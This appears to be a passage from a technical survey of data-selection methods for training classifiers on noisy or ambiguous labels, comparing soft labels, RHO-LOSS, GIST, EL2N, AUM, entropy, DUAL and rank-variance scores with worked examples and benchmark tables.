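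None of these experiments separates ambiguous inputs from correctly labelled examples that are difficult. Both have high losses, so a rule that drops high-loss examples drops both. Qin and colleagues found that the history of the loss helps to separate difficult examples from wrongly labelled ones, because the loss on a difficult example starts high but falls steadily, while the loss on a wrongly labelled one moves erratically. By the 70/30 calculation, the loss on an ambiguous input should instead level off at 0.36 or 1.20, depending on which label it got, until the network memorises that label.

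A more direct argument for keeping ambiguous examples is that labellers' disagreement is information about the input, which a single label doesn't record. Xie and He (2025), in *Learning from Ambiguous Data with Hard Labels*, treat a single recorded label as one random draw from the input's distribution of labels. They argue that training on such labels as if they were certain may produce overconfident models that generalise poorly. They tested a training method that allows for this randomness on ambiguous images they made by mixing, and it generalised better than the baselines.

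When several people have labelled each input, the share of votes for each class can serve as the label. This *soft label* would be 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B for the 70/30 input. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) compares training on soft labels with training on a single label per example, on three datasets of images and text. Soft labels gave equal or better accuracy and reduced the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the labellers' votes, measured as Σ q_k ln(q_k/p_k), by 32% on average. The model's uncertainty also followed the labellers' disagreement more closely.

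Soft labels mainly improve the model's probabilities, so the case for them is weaker if only accuracy matters. A majority vote labels the 70/30 input as A, and a model trained on that label can still classify the input correctly. Someone who needs only the most likely class may not want to pay for extra labels, but someone who acts on the model's confidence probably should.

Soft labels would also remove most of the selection problem, although the experiments on soft labels do not test this. If every example in the 70/30 group has the label (0.7, 0.3), the error vector and the gradient norm are both zero at p = 0.70. A method that selects by gradient norm would therefore stop choosing these examples once the model has learnt the split, and would not push the prediction towards 0.50. Selecting by loss would still go wrong, because the loss on a soft label cannot fall below the label's entropy,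 here 0.61. That entropy has to be subtracted before the loss can be used as a score.

With only a few labellers, the votes are a rough estimate of the split. Three labellers would all agree on about 37% of the 70/30 inputs, which would then look unambiguous. Even so, a few labels per input bring the prediction close to the true 0.70. Under the same assumptions as before, the prediction with uncorrected sampling by gradient norm settles at 0.60 with one label per input, 0.67 with two and 0.68 with three.

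Extra labels are not always available. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) gives the example of logged data about one-time events that nobody can observe again. It proposes keeping the single label and adding some information about the other classes, from which a program can build a soft label without a second labeller. Where neither extra labels nor this added information can be obtained, the evidence favours leaving ambiguous examples in the data at their natural frequency. Uniform sampling does this by default, and weighted importance sampling does it on average.

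## Subtracting the loss of a reference model

A score that uses only the current model does not show whether more training would remove an example's loss. If a second model trained on other data also gives the recorded label a low probability, the label is probably wrong or ambiguous, or the input is very unusual.

Reducible holdout loss selection (RHO-LOSS), which Mindermann and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses such a *reference model*. They train it on held-out data, meaning labelled examples set aside from the main training set, and score each training example as

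score = loss under the current model − loss under the reference model

The reference model's loss estimates the irreducible loss, so subtracting it from the current loss estimates how much of that loss training can still remove. The method then selects the k examples with the largest difference.

### Deriving the score

The aim is to pick the example that would most reduce the loss on held-out data. Let T be the data the model has trained on so far, H the held-out set, and X and Y the inputs and labels in H. For a candidate example (x, y), the goal is the highest possible value of p(Y | X, x, y, T), the probability of the held-out labels after training on the candidate. Training on every candidate to find out would take far too much computation. Bayes' rule gives another way to write this probability:

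p(Y | X, x, y, T) = p(y | x, H, T) · p(Y | X, x, T) / p(y | x, X, T)

The derivation assumes conditional independence, which here means that an input without its label gives no information about the labels of other inputs. So x drops out of p(Y | X, x, T), which is then the same for every candidate, and X drops out of the denominator. Taking logarithms gives

ln p(Y | X, x, y, T) = [−ln p(y | x, T)] − [−ln p(y | x, H, T)] + constant

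The first bracket is the candidate's loss under the current model, and the second is its loss under a model also trained on the held-out set.

If the current model gives a label a probability of 0.2, and learning from the held-out set would triple this to 0.6, then training on the example would also triple the joint probability of the held-out labels, which lowers their total loss by ln 3, or about 1.10. The two factors are equal, so a wrong label that the held-out data make no more probable cannot help to predict the held-out labels.

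### Three approximations

The derivation describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which averages over all parameter values according to how well they fit the data. RHO-LOSS replaces it in three steps:

1. Ordinary training by gradient descent replaces Bayesian learning.
2. The reference model learns from the held-out data only and stays fixed, although the formula requires a model trained on T as well.
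3. The reference model is smaller than the model being trained.

Mindermann and colleagues measured how much each step changes the ranking of examples. Their most faithful version used five networks, retrained to convergence after every selected batch. They compared rankings over the first epoch on QMNIST digits, with 10% random label noise and duplicated images, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

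| Version, with changes added in turn | Rank correlation with the most faithful version |
|---|---|
| One network instead of five | 0.75 |
| One gradient step per batch | 0.76 |
| Reference model not updated | 0.63 |
| Reference model with a quarter of the parameters | 0.51 |

Some of the drop occurs because each version trains on its own selection, so the models become more different from each other. Still, a correlation of 0.51 is too low for the derivation to guarantee that the final method works. The derivation motivates the form of the score, but the evidence for using the score comes from the training results.

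### The algorithm

1. Train the reference model on the held-out data. Keep the version with the lowest loss on examples it did not train on, which usually comes early in training.
2. Run it once over the training set and store each example's loss.
3. At each training step, compute the losses of a large random batch under the current model and subtract the stored losses.
4. Train on the examples with the highest scores.

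Batch normalisation, a common network layer that rescales its inputs using batch averages, makes an example's loss depend on the other examples in its batch. Mindermann and colleagues compute these averages separately for the large and small batches, and warn that this choice can affect performance a lot.

The next table shows the score on four made-up examples. The probabilities are those that each model gives to the recorded label.

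| Example | Current model | Reference model | Current loss | Reference loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already learnt | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| Mislabelled | 0.025 | 0.03 | 3.69 | 3.51 | 0.18 |
| Ambiguous, split evenly | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| Not yet learnt | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.63 |

Selection by loss would take the mislabelled example first, whereas RHO-LOSS takes the one the model has not yet learnt. Its score is ln(r/p), where p is the current model's probability for the recorded label and r is the reference model's. The score is positive exactly when the reference model gives the label the higher probability.

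### Results on images

Mindermann and colleagues trained on the top tenth of each large batch. CINIC-10 is a larger set of small photographs in ten classes. The noisy versions have 10% random label noise.

| Dataset | Final accuracy, uniform | Final accuracy, RHO-LOSS | Target accuracy | Epochs, uniform | Epochs, RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 91% | 80% | 79 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy | 85% | 91% | 75% | 62 | 27 |
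| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 61% | 52.5% | 133 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100, noisy | 50% | 60% | 47.5% | 116 | 65 |
| CINIC-10 | 80% | 83% | 77.5% | 97 | 38 |
| CINIC-10, noisy | 78% | 82% | 67.5% | 38 | 17 |
| Clothing-1M | 70% | 72% | 69% | 30 | 2 |

The noise lowered RHO-LOSS's accuracy by at most one point. Both terms of the score matter. On noisy CIFAR-10, selecting by the current loss alone ended at 28% accuracy, and selecting the examples with the lowest reference loss ended at 62%.

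The setup of the CIFAR comparisons gives RHO-LOSS an advantage, though. Every method trained on half of the training set, and the other half served as held-out data, so only RHO-LOSS learned from those 25,000 labels. RHO-LOSS gained six points on noisy CIFAR-10, but it also gained four without noise.

In a fairer test that needed no extra labels, Mindermann and colleagues split the training set in two, trained a reference model on each half, and used it to score the other half. On clean data, RHO-LOSS reached a final accuracy of 92.2% on CIFAR-10, against 90.8% for uniform sampling. The figures were 68.1% and 67.8% on CIFAR-100, and 82.1% and 80.1% on CINIC-10. RHO-LOSS was still much faster, reaching 90% on CIFAR-10 in 47 epochs instead of 177. On Clothing-1M, where the reference model was trained on a tenth of the same training set, the accuracy gain was also two points. So someone without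 extra labels should expect faster training and perhaps a point or two of accuracy.

### Why a small, fixed reference model works

On Clothing-1M, the reference model was a ResNet-18 with an accuracy of 62%, ten points below the model it helped to train. One such model served 40 training runs across five architectures, and it had trained for 37 times fewer steps than each run. On CIFAR-10, a reference network with 21 times fewer parameters than the main model sped up training at least as much as a full-sized one, although its accuracy was 11.5 points below the main model's.

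The reference model only has to give most wrong labels a higher loss than most correct ones, so it does not have to classify well. If it gives a correct label a high loss, the method skips a useful example, which matters little when there is more data than the training run can use. Mindermann and colleagues found that a small reference model still steered selection away from wrong labels and from examples the main model already classified correctly.

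A weak reference model lets some wrong labels through. Suppose it gives a wrong label a probability of 0.10, while the more confident current model gives it p = 0.025. The score is then ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which is higher than the score of the not-yet-learnt example in the table. The method therefore trains on the wrong label, and p rises. The score reaches zero at p = 0.10, long before the network has memorised the label. Updates from correctly labelled examples may push p down again, so the method can select the wrong label again, but only until p is back at 0.10.

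This limit exists only because the reference model stays fixed. If it also trained on the selected examples, r would rise along with p, and the score could stay high. Mindermann and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20% random label noise. Final accuracy was 88.6% with a fixed reference model and 86.1% with an updated one. The updated version selected more wrong labels late in training, and its reference model became less accurate because it was training on examples chosen for what a different model had not yet learned.

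Updating the reference model helped at first. On clean CIFAR-10, training reached 60% accuracy in 13 epochs with updates, compared with 18 epochs without them. But accuracy never passed 88% with updates, while it reached 90% without them.

### When the reference model shares the errors

A reference model trained on held-out data with random label errors still gives wrong labels a high loss, because random errors have no pattern to learn. Class confusion does have a pattern, so if the held-out labels contain the same confusion, the reference model can learn it and give those wrong labels a low loss. Subtracting the reference loss may then fail to filter them out.

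In the earlier example, labellers give 40% of one class the name of a similar class. A current model that has learnt the confusion gives the true class 0.60 and the other 0.40. If the held-out labels are clean, the reference model might give the true class 0.95 and the other 0.03. Wrong labels score ln(0.03/0.40), or −2.59, and correct ones score 0.46, so the method picks the correctly labelled examples, and training on them undoes the confusion.

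If the held-out labels contain the same confusion, the reference model also gives 0.60 and 0.40. When the current model has mostly got the class right, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, wrong labels score ln(0.40/0.10), or 1.39, and correct ones score −0.41. The method therefore does not filter out plausible class confusion that the reference model shares, and it selects wrong labels until the current model has learnt that confusion too. The damage is no worse than under uniform sampling, which also ends at 0.60.

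By the same arithmetic, subtracting the reference loss helps with ambiguous inputs, where the model should learn the split between labels. For inputs that labellers split 70 to 30, top-k selection by loss drives p, the model's probability for the majority label, towards 0.50. If the reference model has learnt the true split, RHO-LOSS selects the minority label when p is above 0.70 and the majority label when p is below 0.70, so p settles at 0.70. This holds under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation.

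On QMNIST, Mindermann and colleagues found that RHO-LOSS, unlike selection by loss or gradient norm, stayed robust to random label noise, to ambiguous digits and to flipping half the labels in easily confused classes. Their description suggests that they flipped only training labels. If so, the test on confused classes covers only a reference model trained on clean labels. Clothing-1M comes closer to testing errors shared by both models, because the reference model learned from the same web labels. The two-point gain there shows that shared errors need not ruin the method, but nobody measured how many confused labels it selected.

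A modest set of carefully checked held-out labels is therefore probably worth paying for when the label errors follow a pattern. The held-out set must also resemble the data the model will be used on, because the loss on that set defines the score.

### Rare groups

A rare class also has few held-out examples, so the reference model learns it badly. Suppose the current model gives a correctly labelled example of such a class a probability of 0.10 and the reference model gives it 0.12. The score is 0.18, the same as for the mislabelled example in the table. The score therefore cannot distinguish an unlearnable example from one whose class has few or no examples in the held-out set.

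Mindermann and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-100 in which a fifth of the classes supplied 80% of the data. RHO-LOSS selected somewhat fewer examples of the other classes than uniform sampling did, while selecting by loss or gradient norm picked more. The paper counts selecting fewer rare examples as an advantage when the rare classes are also rare at test time. It also warns that subset selection could improve or worsen performance on minority groups, and suggests a deliberately unbiased held-out set as a possible remedy.

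*REDUCR* (Bankes, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2023) reports the accuracy of the worst-performing class as well as the average. On Clothing-1M, RHO-LOSS raised average accuracy from 69.6% to 71.1% but lowered worst-class accuracy from 39.2% to 27.8%, although worst-class accuracy varied a lot between runs. On the paper's five other datasets, RHO-LOSS improved worst-class accuracy compared with uniform sampling. Clothing-1M is both noisy and unbalanced, and its worst class is much more common in the test set than in the training set.

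Their own method gives each class a weight that grows when the current model does badly on that class in the held-out set. It also trains one reference model per class on held-out data, giving that class more weight. Worst-class accuracy on Clothing-1M rose to 53.9% and average accuracy to 72.7%. The extra computation grows with the number of classes, so on CIFAR-100 they merged the classes into 20 groups.

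### Computation, and less favourable comparisons

RHO-LOSS requires training the reference model, scoring the whole training set with it once, and running a forward pass on every large batch. *Partial Forward Blocking* criticises the computation needed to train the reference model in particular. Mindermann and colleagues point out that many runs can share one reference model. On Clothing-1M, RHO-LOSS matched the best accuracy of uniform sampling with 2.7 times less computation, including the training of the reference model.

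Elsewhere the savings are smaller. *Towards Accelerated Model Training via Bayesian Data Selection* (Deng, Cui and Zhu, 2023) reports that an epoch on CIFAR-100 takes 14 seconds with uniform sampling and 18 with RHO-LOSS. Multiplying these times by the paper's epoch counts gives 910 seconds to reach 40% accuracy with uniform sampling and 864 with RHO-LOSS. RHO-LOSS therefore saves 26% of the epochs but only 5% of the time, not counting the time to train the reference model. For a target of 52.5%, it saves 26% of the time.

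Kaddour and colleagues found no gain from RHO-LOSS when they pre-trained the language model BERT for 24 hours, counting the selection passes but not the computation for the reference model. The loss on unseen text was 2.16 with RHO-LOSS and 2.10 without it. In a second test, which also left out the selection time, RHO-LOSS gave a slightly better loss (2.19 against 2.21) but a worse average on the GLUE language tests (77.2 against 77.8). That run actually took about 5.3 times as long as ordinary training, because a single machine did all the scoring.

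Two recent comparisons on images are also unfavourable. *Bandit Guided Submodular Curriculum for Adaptive Subset Selection* (2025) reports that RHO-LOSS reached reasonable accuracy within a few epochs, then hardly improved and ended below competing methods. One possible reason is that, late in training, p is close to 1 on most correct labels, so their ln(r/p) scores are slightly negative, and wrong labels with a very small p can move to the top. The reference model also trained for 100 epochs, which may be too long if no earlier version was kept.

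In 2026, Horváth and colleagues used the RHO-LOSS score in a weighted sampler with correcting weights. The sampler did worse than uniform sampling in every setting, including on clean data. When the errors were on the examples with the largest gradients, its average accuracy was between 10% and 60%, compared with 75% and 87% for uniform sampling, and results varied greatly between runs. They attribute this to the sampler concentrating on a few high-scoring examples, and stress that their sampler is not the published top-k method.

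Weights are also a poor match for this score in principle, because avoiding wrong labels improves the average update and weights that correct for the selection undo that improvement. RHO-LOSS is therefore better used with its top-k rule, although this gives up the protection that weights provide if the reference model is bad.

### Replacing the held-out data or the loss

Deng and colleagues use CLIP as the reference model, so they don't need a held-out set. CLIP learned from images paired with text and can classify photographs without training on the task. Their score replaces the current model's single prediction with predictions from many sampled versions of its last layer, to account for uncertainty about the model's parameters.

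On noisy CIFAR-10, their method and RHO-LOSS both ended at 91% accuracy. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class was 100 times the size of its smallest, uniform sampling reached 56%, RHO-LOSS 62% and their method 68%. They attribute part of the gap to a reference model biased by unbalanced held-out data. RHO-LOSS still beat uniform sampling, so it can help even when some classes are rare.

The largest gap was on 200 classes of WebVision, a collection of web photographs with many wrong labels, where the three accuracies were 26%, 42% and 61%. This may be partly because a model trained on other data is less likely to share a dataset's labelling errors. But on CIFAR-100, Deng and colleagues' score did equally well with the ordinary RHO-LOSS reference model, so CLIP was not the source of the gain there. They note that their method may fail on tasks that the pre-trained model handles badly.

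According to *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, JEST and ACID later used a pre-trained reference model to select batches for models that learn from several kinds of data, such as images with text, and BLADE (2026) keeps its reference model synchronised with training. BLADE's approach differs from the fixed reference model that did better in the 2022 experiments. Other researchers apply the same subtraction to individual tokens of text.

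*Pushing the Limits of Active Data Selection with Gradient Matching* (Zhang, 2025) proposes the Gradient Informed Selection Technique (GIST), which drops the reference model but keeps the held-out set. A small gradient descent step on a training example with gradient g lowers the held-out loss by roughly the learning rate times g · g_H, where g_H is the gradient of the held-out loss. GIST computes each example's gradient at every step and selects the examples whose gradients align best with g_H.

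To see how GIST treats a wrong label, suppose a three-class model predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for an input whose true class is the first. A correctly labelled held-out example has the error vector (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). A training example with the same input and the correct label has the same vector, so their dot product is 0.26. If the training label is wrongly the second class, its vector is (0.6, −0.7, 0.1) and the dot product is −0.44. When the inputs have the same activations, the dot products of their last-layer gradients are proportional to these numbers. The wrong label gives the longer gradient, so selection by gradient norm would favour it, but GIST ranks it last.

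Zhang tested GIST on Clothing-1M and ImageNet and reports that it consistently beat the baselines over a range of selection ratios. It also selected more evenly across classes, though no rule required this. However, it needs a gradient for every candidate, which selection is usually meant to avoid. The thesis reduces the computation and memory needed by using only some layers' gradients, compressing them or storing them at lower precision. GIST also depends on the held-out labels. If they contain the same class confusion as the training data, the average held-out gradient on the confused inputs vanishes once the model has learnt the confusion, so the score does not correct it.

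## Scores that need no clean data

RHO-LOSS and GIST both rely on held-out labels, and neither detects class confusion in those labels. Without checked labels, the scores have to come from the noisy data alone. The smallest change is to keep selecting by EL2N but skip the highest-scoring examples.

### Leaving out the highest scores

Paul and colleagues, who introduced EL2N, ranked the CIFAR-10 training photographs by their EL2N after ten epochs. They trained a ResNet-18 network on a window covering 40% of the ranking, and moved the window from easy photographs towards hard ones. With the original labels, accuracy rose until the window included the hardest photographs. The best window left out about 500 of them, or 1% of the dataset. After they replaced 10% of the labels with random ones, the best window left out more. Leaving out the hardest photographs helped less when they kept more of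 the data.

The highest-ranked photographs tend to show unusual angles or backgrounds, or to have doubtful labels. Noise moves the best window down the ranking because wrong labels can fill the top. Replacing 5,000 of the 50,000 labels at random makes about 4,500 wrong, since a random replacement matches the true label a tenth of the time. If the wrong labels all ranked highest, a window of 20,000 examples that skipped only the top 500 would contain 4,000 of them, a fifth of the window. Skipping the top 9% would remove them all. Real rankings mix wrong labels with hard correct ones, so moving the window further down also excludes useful photographs.

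Paul and colleagues tune the method's two settings, the start and width of the window, on a validation set (held-out data for comparing models). They advise caution about dropping high-scoring examples without a validation set, because an unusual photograph may be the only training example of its kind.

The validation labels don't have to be clean if their errors are random. With ten classes and 10% of labels wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 90% matches 81.1% of the noisy labels and one with 85% matches 76.7%, so the better model still scores higher. Systematic confusion between classes is a bigger problem, because the comparison can then favour a model that has learnt the confusion.

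### When hard examples are the right ones to keep

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, proved a theorem about how hard the kept examples should be. Their setting is much simpler than a neural network:

- Each input is a list of independent Gaussian numbers, and a flat boundary through the origin separates two classes.
- The training labels follow a second flat boundary, which may be tilted away from the true one. The share of wrong labels is the angle between the two boundaries divided by 180 degrees.
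- A pruner has a boundary of its own. It looks only at inputs, and an example counts as hard if its input lies close to that boundary.
- The learner fits a linear classifier by minimising squared error, with almost no regularisation and far more examples than input dimensions.

The theorem compares rules that keep the same fraction of the data. When the pruner is nearly perfect, keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest test error if the labels are also nearly perfect, but keeping the easiest examples is best if the labels are poor.

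The geometry makes the second case plausible. Wrong labels lie between the true boundary and the tilted one, so most of them are close to the true boundary. With a tilt of about 26 degrees, 14% of labels are wrong. Under the Gaussian formula, if a perfect pruner ranks the data, 27% of labels are wrong in the hardest half and 2% in the easiest half.

The tilted boundary is closer to class confusion than to random label noise, which affects easy inputs as often as hard ones. A nearly perfect pruner is also hard to get, since it amounts to a classifier that already has the true boundary.

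The theorem also doesn't show that pruning beats using all the data. Dohmatob and colleagues simulated "keep hard" and random selection for each combination of good or poor labels and little or plentiful data. Using all the data was best except when the labels were good and the data plentiful, where pruning to a small set of hard examples was best.

Even so, the result agrees in direction with the image experiments, where keeping the examples with the smallest losses did better than random pruning when 40% of labels were wrong and worse when 9% were.

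### Keeping small losses or large margins

The small-loss rule trains on the examples with the lowest loss, the reverse of the usual selection. It relies on networks learning shared patterns before they memorise wrong labels. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the main versions. Co-teaching trains two networks at once, and each picks the small-loss examples in a batch for the other to train on. Someone has to choose how many examples to drop, usually from a guess at the label error rate.

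A fixed drop rate also assumes that every batch has the same share of wrong labels. With 20% errors and batches of 128, the average batch has about 26 wrong labels, but the number usually varies by chance between about 17 and 35. Always dropping 26 therefore discards correct labels in some batches and keeps wrong ones in others. DivideMix avoids this by fitting a mixture of two distributions to the losses of the whole dataset, one for probably correct labels and one for probably wrong ones. This requires an extra forward pass over all the data before every epoch.

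The area under the margin (AUM) scores an example by its training history instead of a single loss value. An example's margin is the logit of its recorded class minus the largest logit of any other class. For logits of 3, 1 and 0, with the second class recorded, the margin is 1 − 3 = −2. AUM is the average margin over the training epochs, and mislabelled examples should have a low AUM.

The cut-off between correct and wrong labels is hard to set. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) reports that most CIFAR-10 examples with a negative area under the margin (AUM) were mislabelled, but on CIFAR-100 up to 40% of the correctly labelled examples also had negative AUM. To set the cut-off, the paper adds fake examples that the network learns in the same way as mislabelled ones, and counts any real example with an AUM as low as theirs as mislabelled. This method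 needs no validation data.

Both approaches can produce a very clean subset, but that subset is not necessarily good. Horváth and colleagues mislabelled the 25% of CIFAR-10 photographs with the largest gradient norms, then kept a quarter of the dataset. The last row is their own rule, total rank variance.

| Rule | Wrong labels in the kept quarter | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25% | 74.7% |
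| DivideMix's loss filter alone | 0.05% | 77.4% |
| Largest AUM | 0.1% | 79.7% |
| Total rank variance | 3.6% | 85.9% |

The two cleanest subsets consist mostly of easy photographs, which teach the network little about the boundaries between classes. Total rank variance selected far more mislabeled photographs but still did six points better than AUM.

The full DivideMix method reached 84.8% in the same setting. It trains on all the photographs but ignores the labels of the high-loss ones. It took 4.8 times as long as the best of Horváth and colleagues' samplers, which reached 84.5%.

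### Entropy instead of loss

Another option is a score that ignores the recorded label. The entropy of a model's prediction, −Σ p_k ln p_k, is zero when one class gets all the probability and highest when every class gets the same probability. In the earlier three-class table, the easy input has an entropy of 0.23 whether its label is right or wrong, the hard input has 1.08, and the evenly ambiguous one has 0.69. The mislabelled easy input, which ranked first by loss, therefore ties for last with the correctly labelled one.

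*When does loss-based prioritization fail?* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) changes Selective-Backprop only by replacing the loss with entropy. In one test on CIFAR-10, half of the training photographs had random labels. The entropy version came within 1.2 times the best error of ordinary training, which was 13.3%, after backpropagating half as many examples as ordinary training needed to reach that threshold.

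The loss version saved less. When it kept half of the examples, it needed two thirds as many backward passes, and its best error was 14.7%. When it kept a third, its best error was 33.7% and it never reached the target.

Entropy did worse than loss in a different test, in which Hu and colleagues replaced half of the photographs with random pixels. Nothing in such an image indicates its class, so until a network memorises the image, its best prediction is close to 0.1 for each of the ten classes. That prediction has an entropy of about 2.30, the highest possible value, so no real photograph can score higher. Loss has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because the loss on the random image is also about 2.30 but a confidently misclassified photograph can score higher. This probably explains why entropy did worse, although Hu and colleagues did not test the explanation.

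Choosing data by entropy protects against wrong labels on clear inputs. But like selection by loss, it keeps choosing ambiguous inputs after the model has learnt them, so it makes selection worse if the dataset has many unreadable or ambiguous inputs.

### Scoring how a prediction changes

The Difficulty and Uncertainty-Aware Lightweight score, or DUAL, measures uncertainty over time. Cho, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty*, record the probability that the model gives the recorded label after each epoch. For every window of ten consecutive epochs they compute

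score = (1 − mean probability) × (standard deviation of the probability)

and then average over all the windows. The three made-up examples below show how the two factors work together.

| Example | Mean probability | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learnt | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Hard, and the model is learning it | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| Mislabelled, early in training | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

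A mislabelled example is very difficult, but the probability of its given label barely changes, so it scores low. This works only before memorisation starts, because memorisation raises both the probability of a wrong label and its standard deviation. The first factor, 1 − mean, allows scoring early in training. The probabilities that change most at that stage belong to fairly easy examples, and this factor shifts the preference towards harder ones. Cho and colleagues score CIFAR data after 30 epochs of a 200-epoch schedule, or after 50 epochs when labels are noisy. Dynamic uncertainty, an earlier score that uses the standard deviation alone, needs the full training run.

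They trained a ResNet-18 network on half of CIFAR-100 after adding random label noise. The table gives its accuracy.

| Wrong labels | All data | Random half | Half with the highest EL2N | Half with the highest DUAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65.3% | 58.1% | 46.9% | 73.4% |
| 30% | 58.3% | 51.4% | 35.7% | 71.6% |
| 40% | 52.7% | 43.2% | 23.4% | 69.9% |

Training on the half of the data chosen by DUAL beat training on the full dataset by 8 to 17 points. In one run with 20% noise, that half contained only 116 of the 10,000 mislabelled images. Stopping ordinary training before the model memorises the wrong labels may also give some of this gain.

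DUAL does badly when the kept share is small. Even with the original CIFAR-10 labels, training on the highest-scoring tenth of the data gave 55.0% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for a random tenth. Cho and colleagues fix this by drawing the kept examples at random, with probabilities that combine the DUAL score with a preference for a certain level of difficulty, which shifts towards easier examples as the kept share shrinks. This sampling raised DUAL's accuracy to 87.1% and EL2N's from 38.7% to 87.0%, so on clean data the loss of accuracy comes from keeping only the highest-scoring examples, and the choice of score matters much less.

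Their results for AUM contradict those of Horváth and colleagues. With 20% label noise, their AUM baseline reached 22.0% accuracy when trained on half of CIFAR-100 and 1.7% when trained on a tenth. Discarding the examples with the smallest margins should remove most wrong labels, but their baseline seems to have kept those examples, so its low accuracy is weak evidence against AUM.

DUAL's noise experiments test random label errors and damaged images, but not labels that are wrong because two classes are easily confused. If many similar images share a wrong label, the model learns that label as a pattern. The probability it gives the label then rises early in training, and the mislabeled images can look like useful hard examples.

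### Disagreement between proxies

DUAL follows one model over time, whereas Horváth and colleagues compare several small proxies at one moment. They sort the dataset by each proxy's loss and divide each example's position by the number of examples to get its rank, so the hardest example has rank 1. Correctly labelled examples near a class boundary tend to get different ranks from different proxies, but a mislabelled typical photograph ranks as hard with all of them.

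They build two scores from the ranks. Disagreement-Regularized Importance Sampling (DR-IS) uses the variance of an example's ranks across the proxies. Total rank variance (TRV) is m(1 − m), where m is the mean rank. TRV is highest at m = 0.5 and falls towards zero for the easiest and hardest examples. Selecting by TRV therefore keeps the middle of the ranking, much like the window of Paul and colleagues.

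The table shows three proxies for each of five made-up examples. In the CIFAR-10 test with 25% wrong labels, the cutoff for the top quarter of examples was about 0.02 for DR-IS and about 0.24 for TRV.

| Example | Ranks | Mean rank | DR-IS | TRV | Kept by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct | 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.0003 | 0.09 | neither |
| Medium, proxies agree | 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.0003 | 0.25 | TRV |
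| Near a class boundary | 0.80, 0.45, 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.032 | 0.25 | both |
| Mislabelled, proxies agree | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | neither |
| Mislabelled, one proxy differs | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.056 | 0.14 | DR-IS |

For the last example, the squared distances from the mean of 0.83 are 0.028, 0.028 and 0.111, and their average is 0.056.

Using ranks rather than losses is essential. Three proxies may give an example losses of 8, 10 and 12, which vary a lot, even though all three rank it as the hardest in the dataset. When Horváth and colleagues used the variance of the raw losses, more than half of the selected labels were wrong, compared with 7% to 9% when they used ranks.

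### One score for sampling, the other for pruning

TRV equals DR-IS plus a second term, the average of r(1 − r) over the example's ranks r. For the last example in the table, the second term is (0 + 0 + 0.25)/3 = 0.083, and adding the DR-IS of 0.056 gives a TRV of 0.139.

In a sampler, the share of visits to wrong labels depends on their mean score divided by the mean score of the dataset. TRV's second term adds about 1/6 to the dataset mean, regardless of the proxies, and 0.12 to the mean for wrong labels, whose mean ranks are about 0.85 rather than 1. The ratio is 0.69 for TRV and 0.44 for DR-IS, so DR-IS visits wrong labels less often and is the better score for sampling.

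Pruning depends only on the order of the scores. In the same test, just under a quarter of the wrong labels fell outside the hardest fifth of the ranking for exactly one proxy (last row of the table). DR-IS selected about a tenth of these and TRV almost none. Wrong labels made up 7.2% of the quarter DR-IS chose and 3.6% of the quarter TRV chose. The AUROC was 0.25 for DR-IS and 0.18 for TRV, and only TRV's is low enough to guarantee that the chosen quarter has no higher a share of wrong labels than a random quarter.

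### Results for the two rank scores

Horváth and colleagues used DR-IS and TRV in a sampler with correcting weights and trained on all of CIFAR-10. The two uniform-sampling columns are the same as in their test of sampling by gradient norm.

| Wrong labels | Uniform | Uniform, best epoch | TRV sampler | DR-IS sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 93.7% | 93.8% | 93.6% | 92.5% |
| 10%, random | 87.8% | 88.8% | 89.2% | 90.4% |
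| 25%, random | 77.7% | 84.8% | 79.9% | 87.0% |
| 10%, largest gradients | 86.6% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| 25%, largest gradients | 74.9% | 81.6% | 76.0% | 84.5% |

The DR-IS sampler drew examples with wrong labels between a third and a half as often as uniform sampling did. It beat uniform sampling in every noisy setting, but by only 1.6 to 2.9 points when uniform sampling was stopped at its best epoch. On the original labels, it scored 1.2 points lower than uniform sampling. It takes as many training steps as ordinary training, so it saves no computation.

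As with RHO-LOSS, the correcting weights restore the influence that the sampler took away from wrong labels. Horváth and colleagues did not test DR-IS without the weights. Removing them would also change what the model learns from the correct labels.

For pruning, they kept a quarter of the CIFAR photographs or half of Food-101.

| Labels | Random | AUM | DR-IS | TRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 87.8% | 80.6% | 87.3% | 86.4% |
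| CIFAR-10, 10% randomly wrong | 81.8% | 82.9% | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100, original | 63.1% | 55.3% | 63.7% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% randomly wrong | 54.8% | 55.1% | 62.0% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 83.4% | 78.2% | 84.3% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 62.3% | 76.9% | 71.4% | 66.8% |
| Food-101, original | 82.7% | 77.8% | 82.9% | 81.4% |
| Food-101, 25% wrong, largest gradients | 70.7% | 75.6% | 73.7% | 75.4% |

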